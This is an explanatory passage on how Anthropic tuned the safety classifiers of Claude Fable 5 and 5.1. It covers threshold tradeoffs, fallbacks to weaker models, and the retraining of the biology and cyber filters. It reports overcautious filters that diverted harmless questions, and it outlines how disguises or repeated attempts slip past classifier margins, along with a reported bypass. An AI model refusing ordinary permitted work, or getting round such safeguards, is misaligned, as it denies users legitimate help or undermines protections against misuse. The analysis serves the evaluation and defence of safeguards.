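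To check whether the curve has improved, the operator can set the new filter's threshold so that its FPR matches the old filter's, then compare recall. If the old filter catches 88% of attacks at an FPR of 0.5% and the new one catches 94% at the same FPR, the new one is better at that setting. A three-quarters drop in false positives is not by itself evidence of a better filter, because raising the old filter's threshold produced the same drop.

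Retraining takes weeks rather than minutes, and customers of a hosted filter generally have to wait for the vendor to do it.

### Answering from a less capable model

When Fable 5's filters flag a request, a weaker Claude model answers it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. This doesn't change the rate of false positives or missed attacks, but users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer instead of a refusal.

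In the million-request example, loosening the threshold is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 214 false positives. If the filter falls back to a slightly worse answer instead of refusing, and that answer is one tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the 14,985 false positives that loosening removes are only as bad as about 1,500 refusals. The break-even point then falls to about 21 refusals per missed attack. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as 100 refusals would therefore loosen a filter that refuses but keep the strict threshold on one that falls back.

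The drawback of a fallback is that an attacker whose request the filter catches also gets an answer from the weaker model. This is acceptable when only the stronger model is capable enough to be dangerous. Because the filter consistently fired on its cyber evaluations, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and so gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from Opus 4.8. A fallback helps much less against prompt injection, since a weaker model can also follow instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. In either case, the weaker model needs its own safeguards.

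Fallbacks don't work smoothly everywhere, either. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on a computer-use benchmark, tasks where Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened scored zero. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves.

### How Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's filters

Anthropic used most of these remedies on Fable 5 within three months. The case is unusually well documented, although nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic.

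#### June: a deliberately wide margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. New classifiers on Fable 5 screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they would catch harmless requests, but put the share of sessions affected at under 5% on average.

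That average hid large differences between users. Anthropic had set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back, so a biology student could trigger the filter constantly while most programmers never saw it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch. The same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but still judged Fable the best model available. The developer Osmani, in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, considered the friction an early problem that could be solved.

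The angriest criticism was of Anthropic's plan to degrade Fable's answers, without telling users, when someone seemed to be developing a frontier language model. Understanding AI reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and that critics feared it would undermine benchmarking and public-interest research. Anthropic gave way the day after the launch and switched to a visible fallback. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic wanted the safeguard because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable protections.

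The critics were right about secrecy on practical as well as ethical grounds. People can't report a false positive if they don't know the filter has acted.

Anthropic also had serious reasons for the wide margin. It judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmless and harmful biology are hard to tell apart, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic later wrote that the alternative to a crude filter was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing it with the filter meant that people could use it sooner for tasks like spreadsheets, and biologists at least got answers from Opus 4.8.

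The margin also protects against jailbreaks, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Many jailbreaks shift the filter's verdict only a little. Suppose an openly harmful request scores 0.9 and a disguise lowers its score by 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 still blocks the disguised request, but a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. A re-test using only the undisguised request would show no difference between the two thresholds.

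Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

#### The bypass and the new cyber classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

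Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the technique got requests through the filter's safety margin, where blocked requests are probably harmless, but did not unlock anything that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

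Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for that increase.

The 99% is recall on a single technique that the classifier was trained to stop, so it doesn't show how well the classifier stops other techniques. It is also a rate per attempt. At a miss rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, although Anthropic expects what gets through to be too vague to help. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the post includes no numbers from those tests.

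The July update lowered the FNR on one slice and raised the FPR on another. The published information doesn't show whether simply tightening the old classifier would have done the same.

#### August: new rules for biology

On 7 August Anthropic announced a large cut in biology false positives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported it as a loosening, which describes the effect on users well. But Anthropic did much more than move a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these steps:

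1. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates content to block from content to allow, and spelled out harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Staff produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. They verified that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

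In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

An 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't show how many attacks the guardrail now misses. Suppose that 100 fallbacks before the update were 90 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. The 15 that remain could be all 10 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, or 15 harmless requests. The FNR for those 10 harmful requests would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. Anthropic's verification makes the second case very unlikely, but "generally" could mean a recall of 99% or 90%. That is a tenfold difference in the rate of missed attacks,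 which matters a great deal for biological weapons.

The main text of the announcement gives no FNR and describes no outside test of the retrained classifier. Comments from outside experts help get the rules right, but they don't measure how well the classifier follows them. The launch post for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives no recall figure for biology either. It restates the 85% as a fall in how often the filters fire on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. That is a narrower claim than a fall in all biology fallbacks, and neither claim establishes the FNR.

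Anthropic's explanation suggests that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would mean a better curve. The diagram also shows the boundary closer to dual-use requests than it was at launch, which means a thinner margin. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from each change.

#### September: the cyber filter again

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also reduced false alarms in cybersecurity. It expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model is still not allowed to develop exploits or to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where such searches more often help attackers.

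Changing which requests are allowed can make a filter look better without improving it. If 40 of every 100 flagged requests are searches for vulnerabilities, and the operator decides to allow them, flags fall by 40%. To measure the filter itself, an operator should label one test set under the new policy and score the old and new versions of the filter against those labels.

The evidence on missed attacks is stronger for cyber than for biology. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1's safeguards on its own collection of harmful cyber requests and reports that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning recall is at or near its maximum. Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less than Fable 5 on a sample of earlier models' traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive. Fewer false positives alongside very high recall are consistent with a better curve, at least on those two sets.

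Both sets have limits. The harmful requests may be too easy for the filter, and disguised versions might still get through. Anthropic drew its separate sample of vulnerability searches from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample leaves out any searches the probes missed. Results for another model, Sonnet 5, show the risk of missed attacks. Its filter blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's but did not catch all of the harmful searches in compiled programs.

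Anthropic also commissioned two outside organisations to test the cyber safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak at "critical" severity, the top level of its scale, though less serious ones may exist. Anthropic kept a wide margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, and the filter is still more likely to fire than the one on Opus 5.

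The next version kept the same general arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards.
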